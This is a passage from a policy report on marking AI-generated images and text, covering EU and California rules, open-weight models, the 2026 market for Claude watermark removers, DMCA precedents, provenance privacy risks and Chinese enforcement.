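| A demonstration widget on a Hugging Face model page | 5 | 0 |
| A Hugging Face Space | 5 | 2 |
| An app that offers an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Of the 50 systems, 19 (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Five of those marked only some of the pictures, so 14 (28%) marked pictures consistently. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; one used both. Nine systems added a visible label, but five of those let users avoid it, in some cases by paying.

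The study could have missed watermarks that have no public detector, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. It also predates the EU's marking duty by more than a year.

Watermarks built into a developer's code were often missing from the pictures. The researchers found the open-source watermark used by Stability AI and Black Forest Labs in six systems that did not disclose it, probably because the app makers had left the default code in place. Many other systems using the same companies' models had no detectable watermark. None of the five widgets on Hugging Face marked its pictures, although Hugging Face supplied the interface and the computers.

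The September 2026 test of ten popular tools by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, described earlier, partly updates the 2025 results. Nine of the ten attached a machine-readable mark, but most of those tools come from large AI companies, the group that already did well in 2025. The test did not cover Hugging Face widgets or small apps built on other companies' models, so it can't show whether the weakest groups have improved.

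### What the EU rules can reach

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from some of its rules, but not from the transparency duties in Article 50. In a summary that probably describes the draft guidelines of May 2026, the law firm William Fry reports that such systems "remain fully subject to" these duties. Publishing the code therefore doesn't exempt a small developer who offers a free image app from marking the app's output.

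The more important gap comes from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that Article 50 applies only to AI systems, and that a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A company that publishes only weights therefore has no marking duty under Article 50. If a user loads those weights into a local interface made by someone else, it is hard to identify anyone who supplied the finished system, because the developers of the model and the interface can each say they supplied only one part.

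The separate rules for general-purpose models don't fill this gap. Developers of open-source models below the Act's "systemic risk" level have to publish a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, but don't have to mark anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the Commission could designate the most advanced image models as posing systemic risk, which might bring a duty to use robust watermarks. Such a duty could change how companies release future models, but it would not add a watermark to weights that are already public.

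The EU Code is lenient on open models. The first draft called for marks encoded in the weights of open models, but in the final version the European Commission only "encouraged" developers to build in watermarking at the model level. The Code also lets open-source signatories discourage metadata removal with a note in their documentation, but this concession is limited because a signatory that provides a complete open-source system must still mark the output.

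A documentation notice is a weak tool. About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation page, according to data from Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. Of more than 4.2 million documentation pages for models, datasets and Spaces, only 1,394 (0.03%) explicitly mentioned the AI Act. Most of those briefly mentioned compliance or who was responsible for it, without explaining how to comply. These figures do not measure compliance, because a developer can mark output properly without naming the Act, but they suggest that few developers use documentation to tell users about their duties.

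Reasonable arguments support the Code's retreat on in-weight marks. Rebuffi and colleagues got their 2026 results from research models that generate pictures by category, not from a written prompt, and the marks fade under ordinary fine-tuning. In-weight marks can also clash with a watermark that an app provider adds later. When the researchers put a second watermark on pictures from their marked diffusion model, the share of correct bits after a combination of edits fell from 83% to about 63%.

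The argument for a firmer rule is that app makers would have to remove an in-weight watermark deliberately, rather than merely forget to add one. The mark would not slow image generation, and Rebuffi and colleagues measured little or no loss of quality. It would therefore be reasonable to require large model developers to build in a mark wherever a tested method exists for their type of model, even though skilled users could remove it. The Code encourages this but leaves the choice to the developers.

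Neither the Act nor the Code does much about copies that people have already downloaded. To meet the 2 December deadline, the provider of an older system could update the version it offered, but it could not change a file on someone else's computer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a Hugging Face announcement that the owner had retired Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". Anyone who had saved those models could keep using them.

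The Act may still apply to what a home user publishes. Its separate rule on deepfakes covers people who use AI systems, with an exception for purely personal, non-professional activity. William Fry reports that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. In its example, someone who shares a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticise the politician's decisions would not qualify, and would have to disclose that the picture is fake, whatever software they used. But a regulator would first have to discover that the picture was AI-generated, which is harder without a watermark, and find out who made it.

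### What California's rules can reach

California's licensing rule requires a developer to cut off or warn a customer that it knows has disabled the marking, so it depends on the developer knowing who its customers are. This can work when a company sells access to a model under a contract, but it works badly when thousands of strangers can download the model without telling the developer how they plan to use it.

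Some developers ask people to register before downloading a model. Registration could turn an anonymous downloader into an identifiable customer, and the developer would then have to act if it learned of a violation. A developer that releases the same model without registration would seldom have anyone to notify. Because the act also doesn't require developers to monitor customers, it gives them a small incentive to know as little as possible.

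The developer may also be unable to end the authorisation. Some open licences, including the widely used Apache 2.0, grant copyright permission irrevocably to people who follow their terms. Many models have no clear licence to revoke. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. California's notice procedure partly avoids this problem because the law itself requires a customer who receives a notice to restore the marking or stop using the system. But the developer still has to find the customer, and the file keeps working even after a notice.

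From January 2027, hosts will have to stop "knowingly" offering systems that don't mark their output. This could have more effect than the licensing rule because a few sites distribute a large share of open models, but it is difficult to apply to a file of weights. If Stable Diffusion's watermark is in the accompanying code, whether the output is marked depends on the user's choice of software. A host could argue that the model complies because its official code adds the watermark. A regulator could reply that the weights alone don't comply, in which case hosts would have to remove most of the older open image models.

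In-weight marks would not fully settle the question, because each carries one fixed message. That message can identify the model but not when it made a particular picture. SB 1000 also requires the disclosure to state whether the system created or altered the content, which a fixed message can't do for a model that does both. Other software would have to add the missing information, unless a court accepted that including it was not technically feasible.

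The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply. A host clearly knows that a model has no watermark if the model's page advertises it or a regulator sends evidence. To find out about millions of other models, the host would have to run each one and try the right detector on its output. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that hosts check automatically whether models have the documentation that the AI Act requires. A similar check for watermarks would be useful, but a host that ran one would know which models failed and have to remove them, while a host that didn't could claim ignorance. A better rule would require large hosts to test their most popular image models and give those hosts a reasonable time to deal with failures.

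Taking a model down stops new downloads from that site, but existing copies stay usable, and anyone who has one can upload it to a host outside California's jurisdiction. The marking duty covers systems that are publicly accessible in California, so it would not apply to someone who runs a downloaded model privately.

### Whom the defaults would miss

Rules on hosts and defaults could still cover many pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the apps and Hugging Face tools that named their models relied on a few developers, mainly Stability AI, Black Forest Labs and OpenAI, so a better default from any of them could spread to many apps. Most people who want a quick picture will probably use a website or phone app, which is easier than installing a model and doesn't need a powerful computer.

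The apps themselves have the clearest room for improvement. Of the 30 apps in the 2025 study that used other companies' models or did not disclose their model, only nine marked any pictures. Their providers have a direct duty under Article 50 if they serve people in the EU, and adding metadata and a watermark to a finished picture requires no new research. Enforcement may be harder than marking, because only three of the 40 providers outside the Hugging Face group were listed in an EU country.

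Hugging Face's widgets are another realistic target. The EU has no rule for sites that only offer models for download, but Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that Hugging Face might count as a provider or deployer when it supplies the interface and runs the model. If regulators agreed, the site could add a watermark to every picture from its widgets, whatever the model's developer had done.

But someone who wants to pass off a fake flood as news can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. They need only one suitable model, and old ones are still good enough for many purposes. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five widgets, chosen from the most downloaded models that had one, and three of them used versions of Stable Diffusion first released in 2022 or 2023. Capable models are also getting smaller, which makes them easier to run locally.

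Even if rules on hosts and app makers raised the share of marked pictures to 95%, the remaining 5% would come disproportionately from people with the strongest reasons to avoid watermarks, along with some hobbyists who had never thought about them. The rules are still worth having because people make many pictures without planning to deceive anyone, and others may later share those pictures as real. They offer much less protection against someone who planned the deception before choosing a model.

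## Can a law stop people from offering removal tools?

A law can make removal tools harder to sell, advertise and find, but it can't get rid of them. Anyone can copy free code, its author may live abroad, and many ordinary programs have the same effect as a dedicated remover. The United States has banned tools for breaking copy protection since 1998, and the ban has worked better against businesses than against free software. A similar ban on tools that remove provenance signals would need careful limits, because some people have good reasons to remove the signals.

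### The removers of August 2026

Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude in August 2026, and removal tools appeared within days. On 11 August, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that Claude models launched on or after 2 August would carry the mark worldwide and that older models would follow.

The most popular remover was free, open-source code by Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, who said the first version took about five hours to build. On 13 August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that a remover on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more than 4,500 stars. This was apparently Meyer's remover, which had more than 14,000 stars by 19 August, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). GitHub users star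 a project to bookmark it or show approval, so stars don't measure how many people ran the program. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week.

Other developers made bolder claims. IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes a free browser tool whose maker said it removed hidden AI marks from text, PDFs, web pages, pictures and data files. Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said he had built a tool to remove Claude's watermark on the day of the announcement and gained 8,500 users within a day, a number Business Insider could not verify.

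Few of these developers could show that their tools removed the watermark. Claude's mark is in its choice of words, so a program has to rewrite the text to damage it. SC Media, citing an investigation by BleepingComputer, reports that the tools often did something much easier, such as deleting metadata or hidden characters. Some developers, including Meyer, admitted that the rewriting did not work yet. Accounts from the following week say that Meyer's tool also rewrites text, but does not guarantee that the mark is gone. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm whether the tools worked, because the company had not released a detector.

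There may also have been little to remove. Stanciuc reports that marking began on 2 August, but *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement as referring to "future Claude models".

The watermark may still be easy to remove. Thibaud Gloaguen, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider that there will always be a way to do it, such as rewording the whole text. An ordinary chatbot can do that, so in August it probably worked better than most of the programs advertised as watermark removers.

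Visible marks had caused a similar rush a year earlier. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites for removing the logo from Sora 2 videos, and all three that it tested worked. Users can see whether a logo is gone, but without a public detector they can't tell whether a tool has removed an invisible mark, and they may be installing unknown software for nothing.

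### What a purpose test catches

Suppose the EU turned the Code's promise on removal tools into a law that applied to everyone. The test would be whether a tool's purpose is to circumvent AI markings, which would probably sort common tools like this:

| Tool | Effect on provenance signals | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Program offered as an AI watermark remover | May remove the watermark, or only metadata | Caught, even if it doesn't work |
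| Metadata cleaner offered for privacy | Deletes the manifest along with location data | Not caught |
| Photo editor | Can drop the manifest and weaken the watermark | Not caught, unless the maker promotes it for removal |
| Screenshot function | Loses the manifest but usually keeps the watermark | Not caught |
| General image model or chatbot | Can remove a watermark by redrawing or rewriting | Not caught |
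| Rewriting service offered for evading AI detectors | Can destroy a text watermark | Unclear, since many detectors judge style and don't look for a mark |

Meyer's program would be an easy case because its purpose is clear from its name. He told Business Insider that he supports attribution and objects only to this technique, which he said "treats authorship as a binary thing". That is a reasonable opinion about policy, but it doesn't change the program's purpose.

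A developer could respond by offering the same program as a "text polisher" and letting users discover that it also removes marks. The test is therefore better at limiting how removal tools are advertised than whether they are available. Limiting advertising is still useful, because people who don't know how to remove a mark will probably search for a remover by name.

A test based on effects would deal with renamed tools but cover far too much, including every screenshot function. Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that it would also cover every text editor that strips metadata. Edwards, a professor of internet law, uses such an editor whenever she prepares a Word document for posting online.

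The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law on copy protection, has a test that falls between the two. Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*, a casebook chapter, reprints the text of section 1201, which bans supplying a tool that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
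- Its supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention.

The second condition would help with the renamed program. If the program removes watermarks well but polishes text badly, it has little other use. A general chatbot would meet none of the three conditions.

### What current law in Europe covers

The EU does not currently ban people from offering removal tools. Dmitri Roussinov, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, told Business Insider that the AI Act doesn't expressly forbid third parties to remove watermarks. Konrad Kollnig, a co-author of the 2025 study of 50 image tools, thinks that neither the Act nor Anthropic's terms prohibit people from making or sharing removers.

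Edwards agrees about the Act but is less sure about the terms. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", which could cover a removal tool, but they bind only developers who have a Claude account. Anthropic could suspend such a developer's account or sue for breach of contract. Edwards doubts that it would sue Meyer, because a lawsuit would make many of its users even angrier.

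Roussinov also suggested that a removal tool that rewrites text with AI might have to mark its own output, although the supplier could try to claim the Act's exemption for systems that don't substantially alter the user's input. If the supplier publishes only code and users connect it to their own model, it may also be hard to show that the supplier provides an AI system.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act creates a similar-looking offence of supplying tools for hacking or for attacks that overload a website. Edwards thinks it probably doesn't cover watermark removers, and proving intent would be difficult. Removing a mark from a document on one's own computer doesn't involve breaking into anyone else's.

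### DeCSS and youtube-dl

The US ban on circumvention tools has a much longer record. In 1997 film studios began releasing DVDs encrypted with a system called CSS, and they gave the keys only to licensed makers of DVD players. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a DVD and lets the user copy the film. The evidence suggested that he wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player at the time.

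Johansen posted the program on his website, and within months hundreds of other sites had copies. The studios sent letters demanding that those sites remove it, but some refused. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, an American magazine publisher who had posted DeCSS with an article about it. The trial court barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that had it, and treated Johansen's interest in Linux as irrelevant. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

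The studios won completely against Corley, but other people still had the program. The ban was more effective against companies. In 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios, an American firm, to stop selling its software for copying DVDs, and the firm closed later that year.

A dispute over youtube-dl, a free program for downloading online videos, ended differently. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America told GitHub that the program violated section 1201 by getting around YouTube's protection. GitHub took the project down, and users soon posted new copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that youtube-dl didn't circumvent anything. GitHub restored the project in November and promised to have experts review future section 1201 complaints. No US court ruled on the dispute.

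GitHub acted far faster than a court could have, but it had to judge the tool's purpose based on only one side's claims. It would face the same decision over a watermark remover if the United States passed a ban. Meyer's program would probably be easier to judge than youtube-dl, which has many uses besides copying music.

In *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, Asay (2024) searched for every court opinion that applied section 1201 between late 1998 and early 2022. He found only 209, about nine a year, and 17 of them came from appeals courts. Plaintiffs usually won, partly because many defendants were individuals who never responded to the lawsuit. In some of these defaults, courts awarded millions of dollars in damages. We can't tell from this count how many developers the law deterred, since someone who decides not to release a tool never appears in court.

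The law also had effects that its supporters had not emphasised. Fear of music piracy helped to get it passed, but only a couple of the opinions involved music, while nearly half involved software. In one case, Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, sued Skylink, a rival whose remote control worked with Chamberlain's doors. The appeals court rejected the claim in 2004 because Skylink's product had no connection to copyright infringement. An AI company could try to use a broad ban on provenance removers in a similar way, for example by suing the maker of a rival photo editor that fails to preserve its marks.

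### How far the comparison holds

Section 1201 of the DMCA itself almost certainly doesn't cover AI watermark removers. It protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work or limit copying, and a provenance signal does neither, since anyone can still open and copy a marked picture. The DMCA has a separate rule on removing information such as an author's name, but it applies only when the removal helps or hides copyright infringement, and it doesn't ban tools.

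Enforcement would also be weaker because companies would have less financial reason to sue. A studio can lose money when people use a tool to copy its films, but an AI company loses very little when a user removes the watermark from a picture of a flood that its model generated. Public authorities would therefore have to bring most cases, and these would compete for staff and money with cases about other online harms.

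However, the argument for targeting suppliers is stronger for provenance signals than it was for copy protection. Digital Law Online, a legal reference site, explains that limiting the supply of tools may stop more circumvention than suing many users. A studio can at least recognise a pirated copy of its film. Suing people who remove provenance signals is often impossible, because a picture that has lost its watermark looks like any other unmarked picture.

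A ban on removal tools could also achieve more than the ban on DeCSS did. A single decrypted copy of a film can supply everyone who wants it, so the studios gained little unless they kept DeCSS from almost everybody. The watermark on each AI picture, however, has to be removed separately. If a ban kept removal tools from most casual users, most of those users' pictures would stay watermarked, even though experts could still find the code. A ban would help much less against a planned political deepfake.

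### Foreign authors and free code

American studios could sue Corley because he was in New York. Johansen was in Norway, where prosecutors charged him under Norwegian law and the courts acquitted him in 2003. The developers of August 2026 were also in different countries, and a US ban would be hard to enforce against Meyer in Paris or Aneja in Tokyo. The EU could enforce a ban against Meyer, but would struggle to enforce it against someone in Japan with no European business.

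Authorities could instead target the companies that help people find and download the tools, as the recording industry did with youtube-dl. Code hosts, app stores and search engines are few, and most have offices in the countries that might pass a ban. If they removed a tool, anyone with a copy could still post it elsewhere, but fewer casual users would find it.

Whether a ban covers free software depends on the wording. Section 1201 applies to anyone who offers a tool to the public or provides it, so it didn't matter that Corley gave DeCSS away. The EU Code refers to tools that a signatory places or makes available "on the market". In the AI Act, that phrase means supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the user pays. If a future EU law used the same phrase, it might not cover a hobbyist who shared a remover outside any commercial activity.

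Free code is also hard to suppress because the usual penalties rely on money. Without sales, there is no income to confiscate and no payment company to cut off, and the author may be unable to pay a large fine. Asay considers the huge default judgments against individuals unfair, and a ban on provenance removers could lead to more. An order to stop distributing the tool, with fines only for people who ignore it, would be more proportionate for an unpaid developer.

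### The free-speech objection

Corley argued that the DMCA violated the First Amendment because computer code is speech. The appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but noted that it also makes a computer do things. Because the ban on posting DeCSS targeted that function and not any message, the court did not apply the strictest constitutional test. It upheld the ban because the ban served a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

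A US court would probably apply the same test to a ban on provenance removers, but the government would find that ban harder to defend. The court in Corley's case compared CSS to a lock and DeCSS to a skeleton key, and the studios held the rights to the locked films. A provenance signal is more like a label, and the person who removes it may have made the picture. The First Amendment also protects anonymous speech, which matters if the label can help identify the speaker.

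The government could cite its substantial interest in preventing deception, but many people who remove a mark deceive nobody. Someone might dislike having hidden data in a family picture, or want a clean file for a video game. A narrower law would be easier to defend. For example, the proposed COPIED Act would penalize removing provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive practice. A ban on tools could similarly cover only suppliers who promote them for passing off AI content as human work or real photographs.

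Banning links is more sensitive than banning the tools because a page that links to a remover may also contain a lot of legitimate speech. The trial judge in Corley's case required the studios to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was illegal to offer, and kept the link in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld the order against Corley without deciding whether the test needed to be so strict. A journalist writing about removers in 2026 would want any new law to include the trial judge's test.

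### People whom provenance data can expose

Some people need to remove provenance data to stay safe. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026 by WITNESS, a human rights group that supports provenance technology, describes seven scenarios in which Content Credentials could help someone identify or track people. The scenarios are fictional but rely on features that C2PA allows.

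Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) reproduces several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that by default adds her account details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is buried in an advanced menu. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, not realising that her name is in the file.

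In another example, a human rights group leaves its staff's names out of footage from a conflict zone, but the credential still records which tool signed it. The group has published other material under its own name with the same tool, and few people in the region use it, so a hostile government can work out who filmed the footage. Checking credentials can also be risky. If a viewer's software contacts an outside server, the server may record who checked the picture, from where and when.

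Neither the filmmaker nor the human rights group used AI, but both would need a program that deletes C2PA manifests. A purpose test would allow such a program if the developer offered it for privacy, though a cautious host might take it down anyway.

The rules make some allowance for privacy. California's duty to preserve provenance data doesn't cover anything that could identify a particular user, so a platform could delete the filmmaker's name and keep the rest. But the law doesn't require platforms to delete the name, and doing so wouldn't help with a clip that she sends directly to a press freedom group. The EU Code makes exceptions for security audits and research, but these don't give ordinary users a general right to remove metadata.

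Better software could reduce the need for removal. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign a file anonymously or under a pseudonym. A photographer could show that she works for a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which of its photographers took the picture, so no court could force the agency to name her. C2PA also has a feature for redacting individual statements from a manifest. Redacting a name would have protected the filmmaker but not the human rights group, because the tool's signature gave the group away. The group needed either a signature that many others shared or no manifest.

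Watermarks pose much less of a privacy problem as long as they contain no identifying information. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic takes this position on its text watermark. Suppose a journalist uses an AI tool to blur a source's face. She could delete all the metadata and leave the watermark, which would show that AI had altered the picture but not who had done it. A ban on watermark removers would not put her at risk, so it is easier to justify than a ban that also covers metadata cleaners.

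This depends on the mark staying anonymous. A watermark can carry a number that leads to a stored manifest, which might contain a name. India's rules require permanent metadata with a unique identifier, which a service with account records could use to trace a user. WITNESS warns that governments could go further and make journalists attach their identity before they publish. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how commercial and government identity systems can connect to C2PA. A law against removal tools should therefore protect only marks that can't be traced to a user. Otherwise it would ban a means of staying anonymous.

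### Writers marked for minor help

Many people who objected to Claude's watermark worried about their reputation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that writes a press release itself and uses Claude only to clean up, translate or format it. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that people hostile to all AI use will treat any mark as proof of cheating. The same author is particularly concerned about non-native English speakers and disabled people who rely on AI tools.

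The usual reply is that small corrections leave too little signal to detect. The Next Web (2026) notes that Anthropic marks even the grammar corrections that the AI Act exempts, but a corrected comma leaves almost no room for a watermark. Bergmann adds that the strength of the watermark might indicate how much of a text came from Claude.

This is right for short texts but less so for long ones. In the simple scheme described earlier, 200 tokens chosen entirely by the model score about 6.2 standard deviations above chance. If the model chose only 20 of them, the score would be about 0.6, far too low to count as a detection. However, the expected surplus of favoured tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. A 10,000-token chapter in which the model chose the same 10% share of tokens would score about 4.4. A score that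 high would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

Claude's method is different, but its signal also builds up over a long text. A novelist who accepts Claude's suggestions throughout a book therefore has more reason to worry than someone who uses Claude to correct a press release. Translation is a problem above a few hundred words, because Claude chooses every word of the translation even though a person wrote the original.

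Edwards thinks Anthropic has been open about the mark's limits, and that false assumptions about it are a problem of social norms. She advises anyone whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark to avoid Claude. That may be fair to a novelist who can work another way, but it is harsh on someone who can't write in English without help.

Even so, this is a weaker reason to remove a mark than the filmmaker's. The mark on a translated article correctly shows that Claude processed it, and removing it would hide that from everyone, including an editor who had a right to know. Detectors could reduce the unfairness by reporting a range, such as "little", "some" or "most" of the text, and by stating that a mark doesn't identify the author. Publishers and schools could also stop treating a detection as proof of misconduct.

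### Security research

Researchers need removal tools to find out whether watermarks work. A later team exposed the weaknesses of Stable Signature by building an attack and publishing the results, and the tests of SynthID also depended on attack software. If a ban discouraged this work, companies would test their marks mainly against attacks their own staff had thought of, and regulators would have less evidence about what is technically feasible.

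Section 1201 has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but Asay found that its statutory exceptions almost never appear in court opinions, which he blames on their narrow drafting. The Library of Congress can grant further exemptions every three years, but they cover only the act of circumvention. A researcher might therefore get permission to break a protection system but not to share the program that does it. The EU Code has a similar gap, because its research exceptions don't extend to the promise on removal tools.

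British practice offers a better model. Prosecutors considering a case under section 3A have guidance to weigh the public interest, and Edwards says this guidance was meant to reassure security researchers. She thinks a developer's claim to be serving the public would probably depend on whether the tool was making money. A ban on removal tools could make the same distinction by exempting attack code that researchers publish to test or improve watermarks, but not exempting anyone who sells that code as a way to disguise AI content.

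## What has enforcement in China and South Korea shown?

China has banned the supply of tools for removing AI labels since September 2025, so it has the longest record of enforcing such a ban. The authorities have removed millions of posts and penalised tens of thousands of accounts. They have published very little about cases against the tools themselves, which were still on sale for a few yuan in June 2026. South Korea has no comparable ban, and it suspended investigations and fines under its new labelling law for at least a year. Removal guides spread quickly there, but South Korea's experience doesn't show whether penalties would stop them.

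### Who enforces the Chinese rules

Two authorities handle most of the enforcement in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, deals mainly with AI companies, app stores and platforms. Its campaigns, called Qinglang ("clean and bright"), last a few months and focus on a published list of problems. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has its own series of campaigns, called Jingwang ("cleaning the web"), and pursues people who use AI to spread false stories. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that the two mandates overlap and that it is unclear how the authorities refer cases to each other.

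In a Qinglang campaign, the CAC sets the targets, its provincial offices inspect local companies, and the platforms remove the content. Practice varies by province. In 2026, Jiangsu's office opened a public complaint channel with missing AI labels as one of five categories, while Guangdong's office combined technical checks with site visits and formal summonses.

Some app stores have tightened the labelling checks that the rules require. Huawei added a special labelling review to its store, according to the CAC's notice on the first phase of its 2026 campaign, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were also rechecking apps they had already accepted, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

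### What the takedown figures count

The CAC announced its first large action under the labelling rules in February 2026, more than five months after they took effect. It has since published several totals, but they measure different things.

| Announced | Accounts | Items removed | AI products | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3,700 | 960,000 | 3,500 | First phase of a campaign against AI misuse, before the labelling rules took effect |
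| February 2026 | 13,421 | 543,000 | Not given | Unlabelled AI content, much of it also false or misleading |
| May 2026 | 98,000 | Not given | Not given | Accounts that posted unlabelled AI content, over an unknown period |
| July 2026 | 26,000 | 6 million | 14,000 | Unregistered models, weak safety filters, data poisoning and missing labels |
| September 2026 | 49,000 | 5.61 million | 2,400 | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors |

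The 2025 figures give a baseline for the scale of these campaigns. They come from The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

The February total is the closest to a count of labelling violations. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that platforms removed the accounts and posts for failing to label AI material. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) gives a broader description, which includes fabricated stories, invented incidents and impersonation of public figures. The total would include someone who posted a fake flood without a label, and it doesn't show how many people the CAC penalised for harmless unlabelled posts, such as an AI picture of a cat.

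The May figure is the least reliable. It appears in OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. The entry doesn't say what period the figure covers, so the 98,000 accounts may include the 13,421 from February, and adding the two figures could count some accounts twice.

Labelling was only one of four main problems in the phase that ended in July, and the CAC did not publish separate totals for each. The September figures include fewer removed items than July's, so they must cover only the second phase, which concentrated on harmful content. The Chinese version of the announcement, 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists example cases of seven types, from AI parodies of classic novels to accounts run entirely by software, but none of the seven is about removing a label.

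### The April action against three AI services

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three services for inadequate labelling: Jianying, CapCut's Chinese app; Maobox, an app for chatting with AI characters; and Dreamina, an image and video generator. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), a translation of the notice, local officials summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and punished the people responsible. The notice doesn't mention any fines, which labels were missing or how many files were affected.

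This is the clearest example of a regulator enforcing the marking duty against major tool makers. The CAC can summon ByteDance, the Chinese company that makes Jianying and Dreamina, at any time, and ByteDance can't reopen under another name as a small seller of removal tools can. The case also suggests that one of the country's largest AI companies was still not fully complying after eight months of binding rules.

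### What the police punish

The police cases concern deception, whether or not anyone removed a label. In August 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. In one, a man used AI to make a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In another, a man falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a car drifting was AI-generated. Most of the people received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

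Ten more cases followed on 24 November. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a user surnamed Ma who made a video showing a famous glass-bottomed bridge collapsing as people fled. Police placed Ma under "criminal compulsory measures", a term that covers detention and other pre-trial restrictions.

These cases may discourage people from making fake news, but they provide no evidence that the ban on removal tools works. Police could have pursued Ma under the same public-order rules even if China had no labelling law.

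Labels can still help the police find the person responsible. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) cites a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University as saying that tracing the source of AI-generated fake news took 12 hours in one cross-border investigation, compared with an average of 72 before. This is a single case, and it depended on a hidden label surviving until investigators read it.

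### Paying for output without a visible label

Users in China can ask for output without the visible label, though the hidden one must stay in the metadata. Qian compares how three ByteDance services handle this:

- Dramart, a service for making short videos, directs users to the option and explains the legal requirements that come with it.
- Dreamina puts a visible watermark on free users' output and lets paying subscribers have theirs without one.
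- Seedance 2.0, offered outside China, leaves the visible watermark off by default. People in China can still reach it through a VPN, which disguises their location.

Selling output without a visible label is not in itself a violation, since the rules don't restrict what providers charge, but it makes removing the labels easier. If a paying Dreamina subscriber generates the flood picture, its only compulsory mark is in the metadata, which a screenshot removes. The picture then has neither label, and the subscriber didn't need a removal tool. Dreamina should still have a log of the request, but an investigator would have to suspect Dreamina before asking for it.

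Providers have left other gaps. Qian reports that some AI companies offer "watermark removal" features that also erase the visible marks their own generators add. With some services, users can get a copy without the visible mark by downloading the picture a different way. Qian could not establish whether the companies intended this.

The overseas versions are a harder problem because Chinese labelling rules don't cover a service that operates only abroad. A video made with Seedance 2.0 can reach a Chinese platform with no visible mark, and the platform then has to detect it. Qian suggests that closing this gap would require countries to coordinate their provenance standards.

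### Removal services still on sale

In February 2026, Xinhua found sellers openly advertising label removal on major shopping and social media sites. Basic tools cost 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and custom services cost thousands of yuan.

Four months later, the tools were at least as cheap. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes an experiment by the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The newspaper searched a second-hand marketplace and found dozens of removal products, most priced between 1 and 10 yuan. It bought two, along with a subscription to an app presented as a teleprompter that contained many functions for removing AI marks.

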